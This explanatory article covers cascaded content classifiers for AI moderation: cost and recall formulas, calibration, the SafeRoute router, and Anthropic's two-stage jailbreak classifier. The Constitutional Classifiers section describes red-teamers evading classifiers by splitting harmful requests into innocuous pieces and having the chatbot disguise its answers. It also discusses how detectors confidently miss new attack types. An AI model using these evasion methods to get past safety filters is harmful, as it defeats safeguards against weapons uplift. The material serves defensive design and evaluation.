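# Cascaded content classifiers: deferring uncertain cases to larger models and training on the resulting labels

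## How a small classifier passes cases to a larger one

A content classifier is a program that estimates whether a message, image or video breaks a rule, such as a ban on threats or on instructions for building a weapon. A cascaded content classifier chains two or more of these programs. The first stage, a small, fast model, checks every item and escalates (passes on) some of them to the second stage, a larger, slower model. Companies that run chatbots screen prompts and answers this way, and social platforms screen posts and uploads.

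The main reason not to run the best model on everything is cost. A video platform may receive hundreds of millions of new uploads a day, and running a large model on all of them is prohibitively expensive, according to *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), which describes a system where a light model first discards the low-risk videos. Text classifiers that reason have a similar problem. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI announces a language model that reads a written policy and works out whether a message violates it, but acknowledges that such a model takes too much time and computation to scale easily across all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal version reviews, and even so, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the same pre-filtering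 to outside developers, but warns that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably outperform the reasoning model on the narrow task the classifier was trained for. This is an exception to the assumption behind most cascades that the larger model is more accurate.

The arrangement comes from computer vision. To find the faces in a photograph, a program has to test an enormous number of small windows, nearly all of which contain no face. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector with 38 stages. A very fast test rejects most of the windows, and later stages apply slower tests to those that remain. A window rejected at any stage is not tested again. Henry Rowley and colleagues had already used a fast neural network to prescreen candidates for a slower one. *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola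 and Jones, 2001), a longer report on the same work, compares a cascade of ten small classifiers with a single classifier of the same total size. The cascade was about as accurate and nearly ten times as fast. Researchers later applied the idea to text classification and then to language models that write answers. In *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (Wang, Augenstein and colleagues, 2024), a query goes to a larger model only when the smaller one is not confident enough to answer it.

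### One message, two designs

When a user asks a chatbot how to open a locked phone, the first stage estimates the probability that the message is harmful, giving a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.31. The operator picks a threshold, a score at which the system flags or escalates a message, to determine how the system uses that estimate. Cascades differ in how many thresholds they have and what happens at each.

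In one design, the first stage escalates messages it is uncertain about, which is usually called deferring. The operator sets two thresholds, perhaps 0.1 and 0.9. The system sends a message that scores below 0.1 straight to the chatbot, blocks one that scores above 0.9, and defers anything in between to the second stage. The phone question falls in between, so the second stage reads it, perhaps along with the earlier conversation, and decides whether to block it. For a yes-or-no classifier, these two thresholds amount to a single threshold of 0.9 on confidence, which is the larger of the score and one minus the score.

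The other design escalates anything suspicious. It has one threshold, which the operator sets low, perhaps at 0.05. Everything that scores above it goes to the second stage, even a message that scores 0.99, and everything below it is allowed. The first stage never blocks anything itself. OpenAI's small classifiers work roughly like this in areas such as biology and self-harm, where they pick out everything on the topic for the reasoning model to judge.

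*GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a cascade in which a model with 147 million parameters passes uncertain cases to an 8-billion-parameter guard model (a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or response is harmful). With the escalation threshold at 0.95, the smaller model passed on 43% of the prompts and 35% of the responses in PolyGuard, a moderation benchmark. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased those shares to 62% and 58%, and improved the benchmark score by about four points on prompts and five on responses. The shares should be lower in real use, since ordinary traffic presumably contains more easy messages than a safety benchmark does, but a first stage that escalates a third of its input saves much less computation than one might expect from a cascade.

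The larger model won't necessarily do better on items the small model is unsure about. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) sets out conditions under which deferring based on confidence works poorly. The larger model may be a specialist that does worse than the small one outside its field, or the labels may be so noisy that the small model defers items the larger one can't judge much better. Some guard cascades therefore try to estimate how much the larger model would improve the result on each item, instead of how unsure the small one is.

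### Recall and false alarms

A classifier can let a harmful item through or flag a harmless one, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two errors. Recall is the share of harmful items the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave the same 1,400 or so items, about half of them harmful, to a range of language models acting as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged just 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo had the better overall accuracy, 68% against 54%, and it would make a dreadful first stage for a suspicion cascade, because more than half of the harmful material would never reach the second stage. Llama would lose little and save little, since it would escalate nearly everything. Gemma-2-9B, which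 missed 7.5% and wrongly flagged 27%, comes closer to what the job needs. (At seven to nine billion parameters none of these models is a natural choice for the cheap end of a cascade. It is the pattern of errors that matters.)

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Viola and Jones set the threshold of their first test low enough to pass every face in a validation set, along with 40% of the windows that contained no face. That test would be useless as a face detector on its own, but it is excellent as a first stage because it removes more than half of the work and loses almost no faces.

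### The cost and recall formulas

Wang and colleagues write the cost of a query as the cost of the small model, plus the cost of the large one if the query goes that far. Averaged over all traffic, this becomes

$$C = c_1 + e \, c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per item of the first and second stage and $e$ is the share of items that the first stage escalates. If the second stage costs a hundred times as much as the first, the escalated share makes up almost the whole bill.

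That share depends on the base rate, the proportion of traffic that is harmful. The base rate is usually tiny, so nearly everything in the second stage's queue is harmless, and $e$ roughly equals the first stage's false positive rate. Viola and Jones pointed this out for face detection, where faces are just as rare among image windows.

For the suspicion design, a harmful item counts as caught only if both stages flag it, which gives

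$$R = r_1 \times r_2$$

with $r_1$ the recall of the first stage and $r_2$ the recall of the second stage on the harmful items that the first one escalates. Even a perfect second stage, with $r_2 = 1$, leaves $R$ equal to $r_1$. It cannot recover a message that the first stage cleared, because it never receives that message. Viola and Jones use the same product for any number of stages, and it is unforgiving. Ten stages that each pass 99% of the faces together pass about 90%. False positive rates multiply as well, and there the product is the whole benefit: ten stages that each let through 30% of the non-faces end up letting through about six in a million.

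The condition on $r_2$ matters when someone predicts a cascade's recall from two published benchmark results. If the same messages are easy for both models, the second stage will do better on the escalated harmful items than on harmful items in general, so multiplying the two benchmark figures will underestimate the cascade's recall. In either case, the cascade's recall cannot exceed $r_1$.

Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Cascade*, tested a two-stage cascade. Their first model, a detector of social bias, often flagged text that repeats a stereotype in order to reject it. On about 10,400 texts, half of them hate speech and half rebuttals of it, the detector wrongly flagged 82.4% of the rebuttals and missed 5.0% of the hate speech. The researchers then sent the flagged texts to a second model, trained to distinguish using a hateful claim from mentioning one. False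 positives fell to 32.7%, but misses rose to 8.3% because the second model could overrule flags but not add them. By the formula, the cascade's recall of 91.7% is the first stage's 95.0% times the second stage's 96.5% or so. The two models were the same size, so the cascade was meant to improve accuracy, not save compute. The evidence that it did so is weak, because the second model alone wrongly flagged 36.6% of the rebuttals and missed 4.1% of the hate speech, which is about the same average error rate.

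For the deferral design the recall formula has one more term. The system blocks some share $h$ of the harmful items outright, because they score above the upper threshold, and defers a share $m$:

$$R = h + m \, r_2$$

Here $r_2$ is the second stage's recall on the harmful items in the band. Harmful items that score below the lower threshold are missed, as in the suspicion design. The designs differ mainly in how they handle false alarms. If a harmless message scores 0.97, a deferral cascade blocks it immediately, whereas a suspicion cascade sends it to the larger model, which may clear it.

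### A worked example

Suppose that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages and that 1,000 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. The figures in this example are invented. The operator uses the suspicion design. The first stage escalates 98% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones. Of the messages it receives, the second stage flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

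The first stage escalates 50,930 messages, of which 980 are harmful and 49,950 are harmless. The second stage correctly flags 931 of the harmful messages and wrongly flags about 500 of the harmless ones. The cascade therefore flags about 1,430 messages in total, with a precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) of 65%. If the first stage alone blocked every message it now escalates, only about one in 52 blocked messages would be harmful.

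Suppose the first stage costs 1 unit per message and the second costs 100. Running the first stage on all 1,000,000 messages costs 1,000,000 units, and running the second on 50,930 of them costs 5,093,000, for a total of about 6.1 million. Running the second stage on all the traffic would cost 100 million, roughly sixteen times as much. If its recall were 95% on all harmful messages, it would catch 950 of them, 19 more than the cascade.

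The 65% precision depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. If the million messages included 100 harmful ones instead of 1,000, and both classifiers were exactly as good as before, the cascade would catch 93 and still raise about 500 false alarms, so precision would drop to 16%. Testing on a set that is half harmful, like Hu's, would not reveal this drop. The second stage's 1% false positive rate may also be too low, because the harmless messages that reach it have already looked harmful to the first classifier. Viola and Jones saw the same effect in face detection, where later stages face harder examples and have higher false positive rates at a given detection rate.

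Next, let the first stage's recall fall to 70% and leave everything else alone.

| | First-stage recall 98% | First-stage recall 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages escalated | 980 | 700 |
| Harmless messages escalated | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| Harmful messages caught | 931 | 665 |
| Harmful messages missed | 69 | 335 |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 500 |
| Precision | 65% | 57% |
| Cost, against the second stage on everything | 6.1% | 6.1% |

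Misses rise from 69 to 335, and 300 of the 335 are messages that the second stage never received. Replacing the second stage with a flawless model would catch only the other 35. The operator would have trouble noticing the increase, because the bill barely changes and the queue shrinks only from 50,930 messages to 50,650, well within ordinary daily variation.

A drop like this can happen without any change to the threshold, when attackers find a new way of wording their requests while other users' requests stay the same. A difference between the data used to train or tune a classifier and the data it meets in use is called a distribution shift. Because of it, a cascade tuned to 98% recall on last year's attacks may catch a smaller share of new ones.

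### When the first stage is confident and wrong

Both designs rely on the score meaning something. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that it is right about 90% of the time on the items where its confidence is 90%. The standard measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of items in it:

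$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Guard models are poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for judging responses. Several of the models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, so a deferral band would pass few of their cases to a larger model. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers it is trained to refuse, the strongest classifier had an F1 score (a joint measure of precision and recall) of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

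A cascade has trouble with confident misses, which are harmful items that the first stage scores as harmless with near certainty, because these items usually don't reach the larger model. In the deferral design, they score far below the band, and in the suspicion design, they score below the threshold unless the operator sets it low enough to escalate a large part of all traffic. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) proposes measuring confident errors as the share of test items that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, and finds that some of the most accurate guard models do poorly on this measure.

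*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied confident misses in detectors of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will read. Biswas fixed each detector's threshold on ordinary data and then changed the type of attack. Across three released detectors, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, and the missed attacks had average scores of 0.01 or less. Those averages are low partly because every threshold was below 0.03, so any missed attack had to score below that. Even so, a deferral cascade would not pass these attacks to the larger model, because no plausible band of uncertainty extends that low. Lowering the threshold further helps only if the missed attacks still score higher than most harmless text, and for some combinations of detector and attack, Biswas found that the ranking was worse than chance.

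Calibration error can fail to reveal harmful messages that the first stage confidently misses. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a first stage that gives every message a score of 0 is right 99.9% of the time with 100% confidence. Its calibration error is only 0.1%, yet it catches no harmful messages. Biswas proves that the contribution of confident misses to the pooled error shrinks towards zero as harmful items get rarer, and reports a detector with a pooled error of 0.06 but an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone. The problem can also occur when harmful items are not rare. On Hu's balanced items, OLMo had the lowest calibration error among the models ranked but missed 54% of the harmful content.

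Recalibration does not solve the problem either. Hu applied temperature scaling, which rescales a model's scores by a single fitted number, usually pulling them away from the extremes. This cut calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6 but did not change the order of the items by confidence, so an operator who defers the least confident tenth of the traffic would defer the same items before and after. A deferral cascade needs the errors to be among the least confident items, and Hu's results on this are mixed. Sending the least confident half of the items to human reviewers lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, but by very different amounts. On a summary measure of the error that remains as reviewers take more or fewer items, OLMo did three times worse than Gemma, even though OLMo was better calibrated.

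The remaining way to find confident misses is to check items that the first stage cleared. In the worked example, with first-stage recall at 70%, some 949,000 cleared messages include 300 harmful ones. If the operator sends a random 10,000 cleared messages to the second stage, about three will be harmful, and the check adds a sixth to the cost of the whole system. Without such a sample, the operator has second-stage labels only for items the first stage flagged as suspicious, so the training data will be biased when those labels are used to retrain the first stage.

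## SafeRoute and other rules for choosing between a small and a large guard model

Every call to the larger model in a deferral cascade uses the same amount of compute, but most calls don't change the result, because the small model was already right or the larger one makes the same mistake. The rule for choosing which items to escalate determines how many mistakes the cascade corrects per call.

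### Chow's rule and the expected-benefit rule

The classical rule comes from C. Chow, who in 1970 analysed recognition programs that may decline to answer. Let $\eta_1(x)$ be the probability that the program's answer on item $x$ is right, and suppose that a mistake costs 1 and declining costs $c$. Answering then costs $1 - \eta_1(x)$ on average, so the program should decline when

$$\eta_1(x) < 1 - c$$

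In a cascade, declining means escalating, and Chow's rule becomes the familiar one of deferring whatever the small model is least sure about. It is the best possible rule if the larger model never makes a mistake. For a larger model that is right with probability $\eta_2(x)$, Wittawat Jitkrittum and colleagues at Google Research prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule is to escalate when

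$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

Here $c$ is the average number of mistakes that an extra call must prevent to be worth making. If an operator would accept at most 20 extra calls to prevent one mistake, $c$ is 0.05.

Suppose the small model is right on 60% of type A prompts and 80% of type B prompts, and the large model is right on 62% and 98%. A confidence rule escalates A first because 60% is lower than 80%. But sending 100 prompts to the large model prevents a net 2 mistakes if they are type A and 18 if they are type B. With $c$ at 0.05, the operator should escalate only B, but a confidence threshold of 70% escalates only A.

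The better rule depends on $\eta_2$, which is unknown until the larger model has run, and by then it is too late to save the compute. Any practical version has to predict the larger model's accuracy from something that takes less compute to obtain.

### When confidence is enough

Confidence alone works as well as the optimal rule whenever both put the items in the same order. The simplest case is a larger model that is equally accurate on every kind of prompt. If it is right 95% of the time on each kind, deferring helps most on the prompts where the small model is least accurate. This doesn't hold for A and B, because the larger model is less accurate on A too.

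Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They compared deferral by confidence with a learned rule, a very small neural network that takes the first model's output probabilities and predicts whether the second model would do better. One version trains on a target of 1 where only the second model is right, −1 where only the first is right, and 0 where they tie. When the larger classifier had trained on all kinds of photograph, the learned rule gained little or nothing. It pulled ahead in three situations:

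- The larger classifier was a specialist, trained on every dog picture but only a few percent of the others. Deferral by confidence kept sending it pictures of other things, on which it was worse than the small model.
- The researchers had scrambled the labels of 10 or 25 categories out of 100. Both models were guessing on those categories, so the calls were wasted.
- Up to 75 of the 100 categories were rare in training but as common as the rest at test time. The larger network coped better with the rare categories, and the learned rule found this out and escalated them.

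The last of these is only a mild distribution shift, because every category in the test had appeared in training and only the proportions changed. Jitkrittum and colleagues leave to future work inputs unlike anything in the training data, which for a guard model include new jailbreaks. The learned rule can also overfit. When the larger classifier was only partly specialised, even a small network, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, did well on its training data but failed to generalise.

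*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, a more recent proposal, addresses scrambled or disputed labels. It splits a classifier's uncertainty into a part that a better model could remove and a part inherent in the item, and it avoids escalating items where the second part is larger. The method needs several labels per item, which a platform would have if it sent each post to more than one moderator.

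The image experiments are hard to copy directly because an image classifier with 100 categories gives the learned rule 100 numbers, while a yes-or-no guard model gives it only one. The rule might learn to escalate messages scoring near 0.3 but not those near 0.7, but it could never treat two messages with the same score differently.

### How SafeRoute trains its router

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the small guard model's internal representations. The small model is Meta's Llama-Guard-3-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and the large one is either the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-Guard-3 or IBM's Granite-Guardian-3-8B. A router selects which of the two models classifies each item.

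To build the router's training data, the researchers ran both guard models on labelled examples from WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and responses. They labelled an example 1 if the small model was wrong and the large one right, and 0 otherwise, including when both were wrong. For instance, the small model flagged a question about how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the large one correctly cleared it, so the question was labelled 1. Examples labelled 1 are scarce, so the researchers had a language model write seven paraphrases of every example and labelled the paraphrases the same way.

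The router's input is the numbers that the small model computes in its last layer at the end of the text. The small model already needs these numbers for its verdict, so they take no extra computation, and they hold far more information than the final score. Features from earlier layers worked less well. When the researchers used a separate text encoder instead, the router overfitted badly. They took this as a sign that the small model's uncertainty can only be detected from its internal features.

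SafeRoute's labels only approximate the expected-benefit rule. They reflect the mistakes that the larger model would fix but not the ones it would introduce, because a case where only the small model is right gets the same 0 as a tie. This can change which prompts are escalated first. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the larger model would fix a small-model mistake on 24.8% of prompts like A (0.40 × 0.62) and on 19.6% of prompts like B (0.20 × 0.98). A perfectly trained SafeRoute router would then escalate A first, as the confidence rule does. Real guard models tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the problem, and the −1 in Jitkrittum's version of the target would remove it.

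Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the cascade can fall short of an oracle, an imaginary router that always knows when the larger model would correct the smaller one:

$$R_{\text{cascade}} \le R_{\text{oracle}} + M \sqrt{P(\text{routing mistake})}$$

$R$ is the average loss and $M$ measures how much the two models' losses typically differ. The bound is loose, because it allows a router that is wrong on only 4% of items to lose as much as $0.2M$. It also holds for any routing rule, including one based on confidence. The argument for training a router is that more data can reduce its mistakes, whereas a confidence rule uses no information about the larger model, however well calibrated the confidence is.

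### SafeRoute's results

On the WildGuardMix test set, the small model had an F1 score of 0.67 and the large Llama model 0.71. The oracle reached 0.81 while escalating only 5.09% of the items, about 86 of 1,689. It beats the large model because it keeps the small model's answer wherever that answer is right. A router that could identify the items to escalate would therefore improve F1 substantially with few calls to the large model.

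The main baseline escalates any item whose entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a score of 0.5, is above 0.5 bits. For a yes-or-no classifier, that means a score between roughly 0.11 and 0.89. Lee and colleagues tested how well each rule identified the items where the larger model would help. Averaged over six benchmarks, SafeRoute's F1 on this task was 0.50 against 0.35 for entropy with the Llama model as the second stage, and 0.53 against 0.36 with Granite. Two of the six benchmarks come from WildGuardMix, the source of the training data. SafeRoute did worse than entropy only on OpenAI's moderation dataset, one of the four benchmarks from other sources.

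Recall matters more to an operator than routing accuracy. With Granite as the second stage, it came out as follows.

| Benchmark | Small model alone | Entropy rule | SafeRoute | Large model alone | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 69.0% | 81.2% | 81.9% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| WildGuardMix, responses | 65.3% | 71.3% | 69.3% | 73.4% | 80.5% |
| ToxicChat | 57.0% | 71.6% | 78.1% | 85.9% | 88.1% |
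| OpenAI moderation | 80.5% | 84.9% | 91.0% | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| XSTest | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.6% | 80.8% | 87.2% |
| HarmBench | 85.4% | 85.4% | 87.6% | 79.5% | 92.7% |

SafeRoute took between 19% and 38% less time than the entropy rule on every benchmark, and its recall was higher on five of the six. On the OpenAI dataset, the higher recall came with more false alarms, and SafeRoute's F1 score was lower than the entropy rule's.

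With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the second stage, SafeRoute raised precision on WildGuardMix responses from 68% to 86%, but recall fell from 65.3% to 64.3%. The larger Llama model catches 62.4% of harmful responses, fewer than the smaller one, and is better mainly because it raises fewer false alarms. An operator who adopted this cascade to catch more harmful responses would catch slightly fewer, and could miss the drop by looking only at the F1 score, which rose from 0.66 to 0.73.

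The share of items that SafeRoute escalates has to be estimated from running times. If every item takes the small model's running time and escalated items also take the large model's, SafeRoute escalated about a fifth of the WildGuardMix responses to the larger Llama model. That is roughly four times as many as the oracle escalated, yet the oracle's F1 score was 0.08 higher.

### What calibration can and cannot change

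A cheaper alternative to training a router is to correct the small model's scores and keep the confidence rule. Post-hoc calibration does this without retraining the model. It fits a correction on a set of labelled examples and applies it to every later score. The methods are easiest to describe in log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the score:

- Temperature scaling, the method Hu used, divides $z$ by its single fitted number. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875, so a cascade that defers below 90% confidence would now defer that message.
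- Platt scaling replaces $z$ with $az + b$, which can also shift all the scores towards harmful or harmless.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down, so it can correct different parts of the scale by different amounts. It needs more data than the other two.
- Contextual calibration subtracts the $z$ that the model gives to an empty message, to remove any built-in lean towards one verdict. It needs no labelled data.

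*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (2026) tests the first three on 18 guard models from four families, using ten benchmarks. Calibration error ranged from 6% to 28% before recalibration and in most cases fell below 2.5% afterward. A calibrated cascade from a 2-billion to an 8-billion-parameter model came within one percentage point of the large model's accuracy at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to the number of parameters, running the small model on every item accounts for 25 of the remaining 45 percentage points. The other 20 cover escalated items, so the cascade escalated about one item in five. The comparison uses accuracy, which combines missed attacks and false alarms.

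Temperature scaling does not explain the savings. Hu found that it does not reorder the items, so an operator can get exactly the same cascade by moving the threshold on the raw scores. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and contextual calibration can move the point of greatest uncertainty away from 0.5 and so change which items count as uncertain, but they cannot rank a message that scored 0.01 above one that scored 0.02.

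In the *SafeRoute* comparison, the entropy rule's average routing F1 with the larger Llama model fell from 0.35 to 0.17 after temperature scaling. The whole drop must come from keeping the cut-off fixed at 0.5 bits while the scores changed. The softer scores pushed far more items over the cut-off, and on WildGuardMix responses the cascade became slower than running the large model on everything. The fixed cut-off also makes the baselines look weaker than they need to be, and tuning it for each method might close part of the gap to SafeRoute.

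Calibration does help an operator set a threshold. Under Chow's rule, the operator escalates cases where the small model's confidence is below $1 - c$, which works only if that model is well calibrated. The threshold also has to carry over from the data used to choose it to new data. *UniGuard* (2026) tests this with a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model that decides only the cases it is confident about and defers the rest. With a calibration term in its training, the model handled about three-quarters of the test cases itself, close to the share its developers had aimed for when they set the threshold. A version without the term handled only about two-fifths. Its F1 score on those cases was high, but a model can achieve that by accepting only easy cases.

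The best calibration method seems to depend on the data. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration worked better for most guard models on prompts, and temperature scaling worked better on responses. *UCCI* (2026), which studies a general-purpose cascade between language models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, reports a calibration error of 0.12 for the raw scores, 0.08 after temperature scaling and 0.03 after isotonic regression. The researchers measured these errors on the same data they used for fitting, which favors isotonic regression because it is the more flexible method.

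Better calibration does not necessarily let a gate send more inputs to the simpler model. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies a gate that sends inputs to a simple model when this can be shown to be safe. Averaged over 35 datasets, isotonic regression cut the gate's calibration error from 0.184 to 0.048 at one setting, but the share of inputs it could send to the simple model fell from 44.6% to 39.8%. The paper concludes that substantial improvement would require a stronger gate.

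*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. No recalibration can separate items with the same score, so a reasoning guard of this kind would make a poor first stage even if it took little compute.

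### GLiNER Guard with an 8-billion-parameter second stage

The cascade in *GLiNER Guard* uses the plain confidence rule without recalibration, and its second stage is the guard model YuFeng-XGuard. In the results table, the columns P and R stand for prompts and responses, not precision and recall, and every entry is an F1 score on harmful items.

| | F1, prompts | Prompts escalated | F1, responses | Responses escalated |
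|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 | 0% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 77.4 | 43% | 65.0 | 35% |
| Threshold 0.99 | 81.1 | 62% | 70.2 | 58% |
| Large model alone | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the cascade sends 43% of the calls to the larger model and closes 57% of the F1 gap between the two models on prompts. Escalating the same share at random would close roughly 43% of the gap, though not exactly, because F1 does not rise linearly with the share escalated. Choosing calls by confidence therefore helps, but not by a lot. Raising the threshold to 0.99 escalates another 19% of the calls and adds 3.7 points on prompts, about what random escalation would add. On responses, the extra calls do worse than randomly chosen ones would.

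At the higher threshold, the cascade's F1 score is still nine points below the large model's. The small model was more than 99% confident about 42% of the responses, and all of the difference comes from those in this group that the large model would have classified better. No confidence threshold below 0.99 would have escalated them. *GLiNER Guard* lists better calibration analysis and better routing among its future work.

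The savings may also be smaller than the parameter counts suggest. In a test that handled one request at a time, the small model took 0.020 seconds and the large one 0.051. At those speeds, a cascade that escalates 62% of prompts takes about 0.052 seconds per prompt on average, slightly longer than sending everything to the large model. At 0.95 it saves about a sixth. Production servers process requests in batches, and with batching the small model reached almost 194 requests per second on one graphics processor, nearly four times its rate on single requests. The real savings depend on how much batching also speeds up the large model.

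### Whether a learned router catches confident misses

Unlike a confidence rule, a router like SafeRoute's can escalate a message that the small model scored at 0.01 if the model's internal state resembles its state in past cases where it was wrong.

There is little evidence that this happens often. In the table above, the small model missed about 234 of the 754 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix. With Granite as the second stage, the oracle would recover about 188 of them. SafeRoute recovered a net 97, and the entropy rule recovered 92 even though it never escalates a prompt that scores below 0.11. SafeRoute chose better, since it needed fewer calls, but these totals are little evidence that it caught many misses outside the uncertain band. The results are more encouraging on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that the router had not trained on. SafeRoute recovered about 76 misses there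 and the entropy rule 53, and the difference probably includes some prompts that the small model had confidently cleared. SafeRoute still failed to recover about half of the recoverable misses on WildGuardMix and a third on ToxicChat.

The router has two weaknesses against new kinds of attack. It learned from failures that had already been collected and labelled, and it uses the same internal numbers as the small model. If an attack produces a state that looks like ordinary harmless text, the small model will clear it and the router will confidently accept that decision, so the miss will go undetected, as it would have without the router. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the router depends heavily on how well its training data covers the cases it will be used on.

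In a test on jailbreaks from HarmBench, the SafeRoute router most often escalated attacks that use persuasive arguments, as the oracle did. It rarely escalated GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of nonsense to the prompt. The small model already handles GCG well, perhaps because its training data contained many examples. The router therefore tracked which known attacks were hard, but all of these attacks were public before the researchers trained it, so the test does not show whether it would do the same for new ones.

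Checking a random sample of cleared items would reveal misses by both the router and the small model. If people decide the cases where the two guard models disagree, the check also provides new training labels for the router.

Lee and colleagues also tried giving the router the larger model's internal activations. This made the router more accurate, but computing the activations made the cascade slower than running the larger model on every input.

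## Anthropic's two-stage jailbreak classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed to stop its chatbot from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It used two fine-tuned language models as classifiers. One read each prompt, and the other scored the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cut it off once the score crossed a threshold. To make the training data, the researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language, and had a language model write examples of each kind. In an automated test, the guarded chatbot refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of production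 traffic.

Both classifiers ran on everything, so this was not a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced it. The team built it in three steps and paid people to attack the complete system after each one, so the results show roughly what each step added.

### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Attackers had found two ways around the separate input and output classifiers. Some split a harmful request into innocuous-looking pieces and told the chatbot to reassemble them, which made the request hard for the input classifier to detect. Others had the chatbot disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. The output classifier missed these answers because it evaluated them without the prompts.

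Such tricks also make the chatbot less competent. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that combined splitting with disguise, and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive faulty instructions. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that people can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

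To fix this, the researchers built an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then scores the answer one batch of tokens at a time, with the prompt still in context. A disguised answer is easier to recognise alongside the instruction to disguise it, and a split request often becomes detectable once the chatbot starts to reassemble it. The change needed no new training method. The researchers ran their existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the whole exchange. This used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, whose output classifier was a smaller model.

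To compare the two systems, Cunningham and colleagues set each to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

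The red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, so the rate per thousand attempts fell from 0.019 to 0.009. Four of the attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### The first cascade

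Anthropic then made this affordable with a suspicion cascade. The first stage was an internal model about a third the size and cost of the second, an exchange classifier fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, whereas OpenAI's small classifiers pick out everything on a dangerous topic. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data, and at that setting the model escalated about 10% of production traffic.

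If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. This is the reverse of the worked example with the million messages, where the second stage made up most of the bill. Here the operator could escalate nothing at all and save only another 23%.

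The new system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier and the more efficient software around it, which would have made it 3 times cheaper than its predecessor even if it had read every exchange. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade and any other changes. The formula predicts slightly more, 2.3, for the cascade alone. Loose rounding of "a third" and "10%" might account for the difference.

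The two-stage classifier uses less compute than the exchange classifier and seemed to resist jailbreaks as well. Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, the same rate of 0.009 per thousand, but they found them faster than they had with the exchange classifier.

### How the probe works

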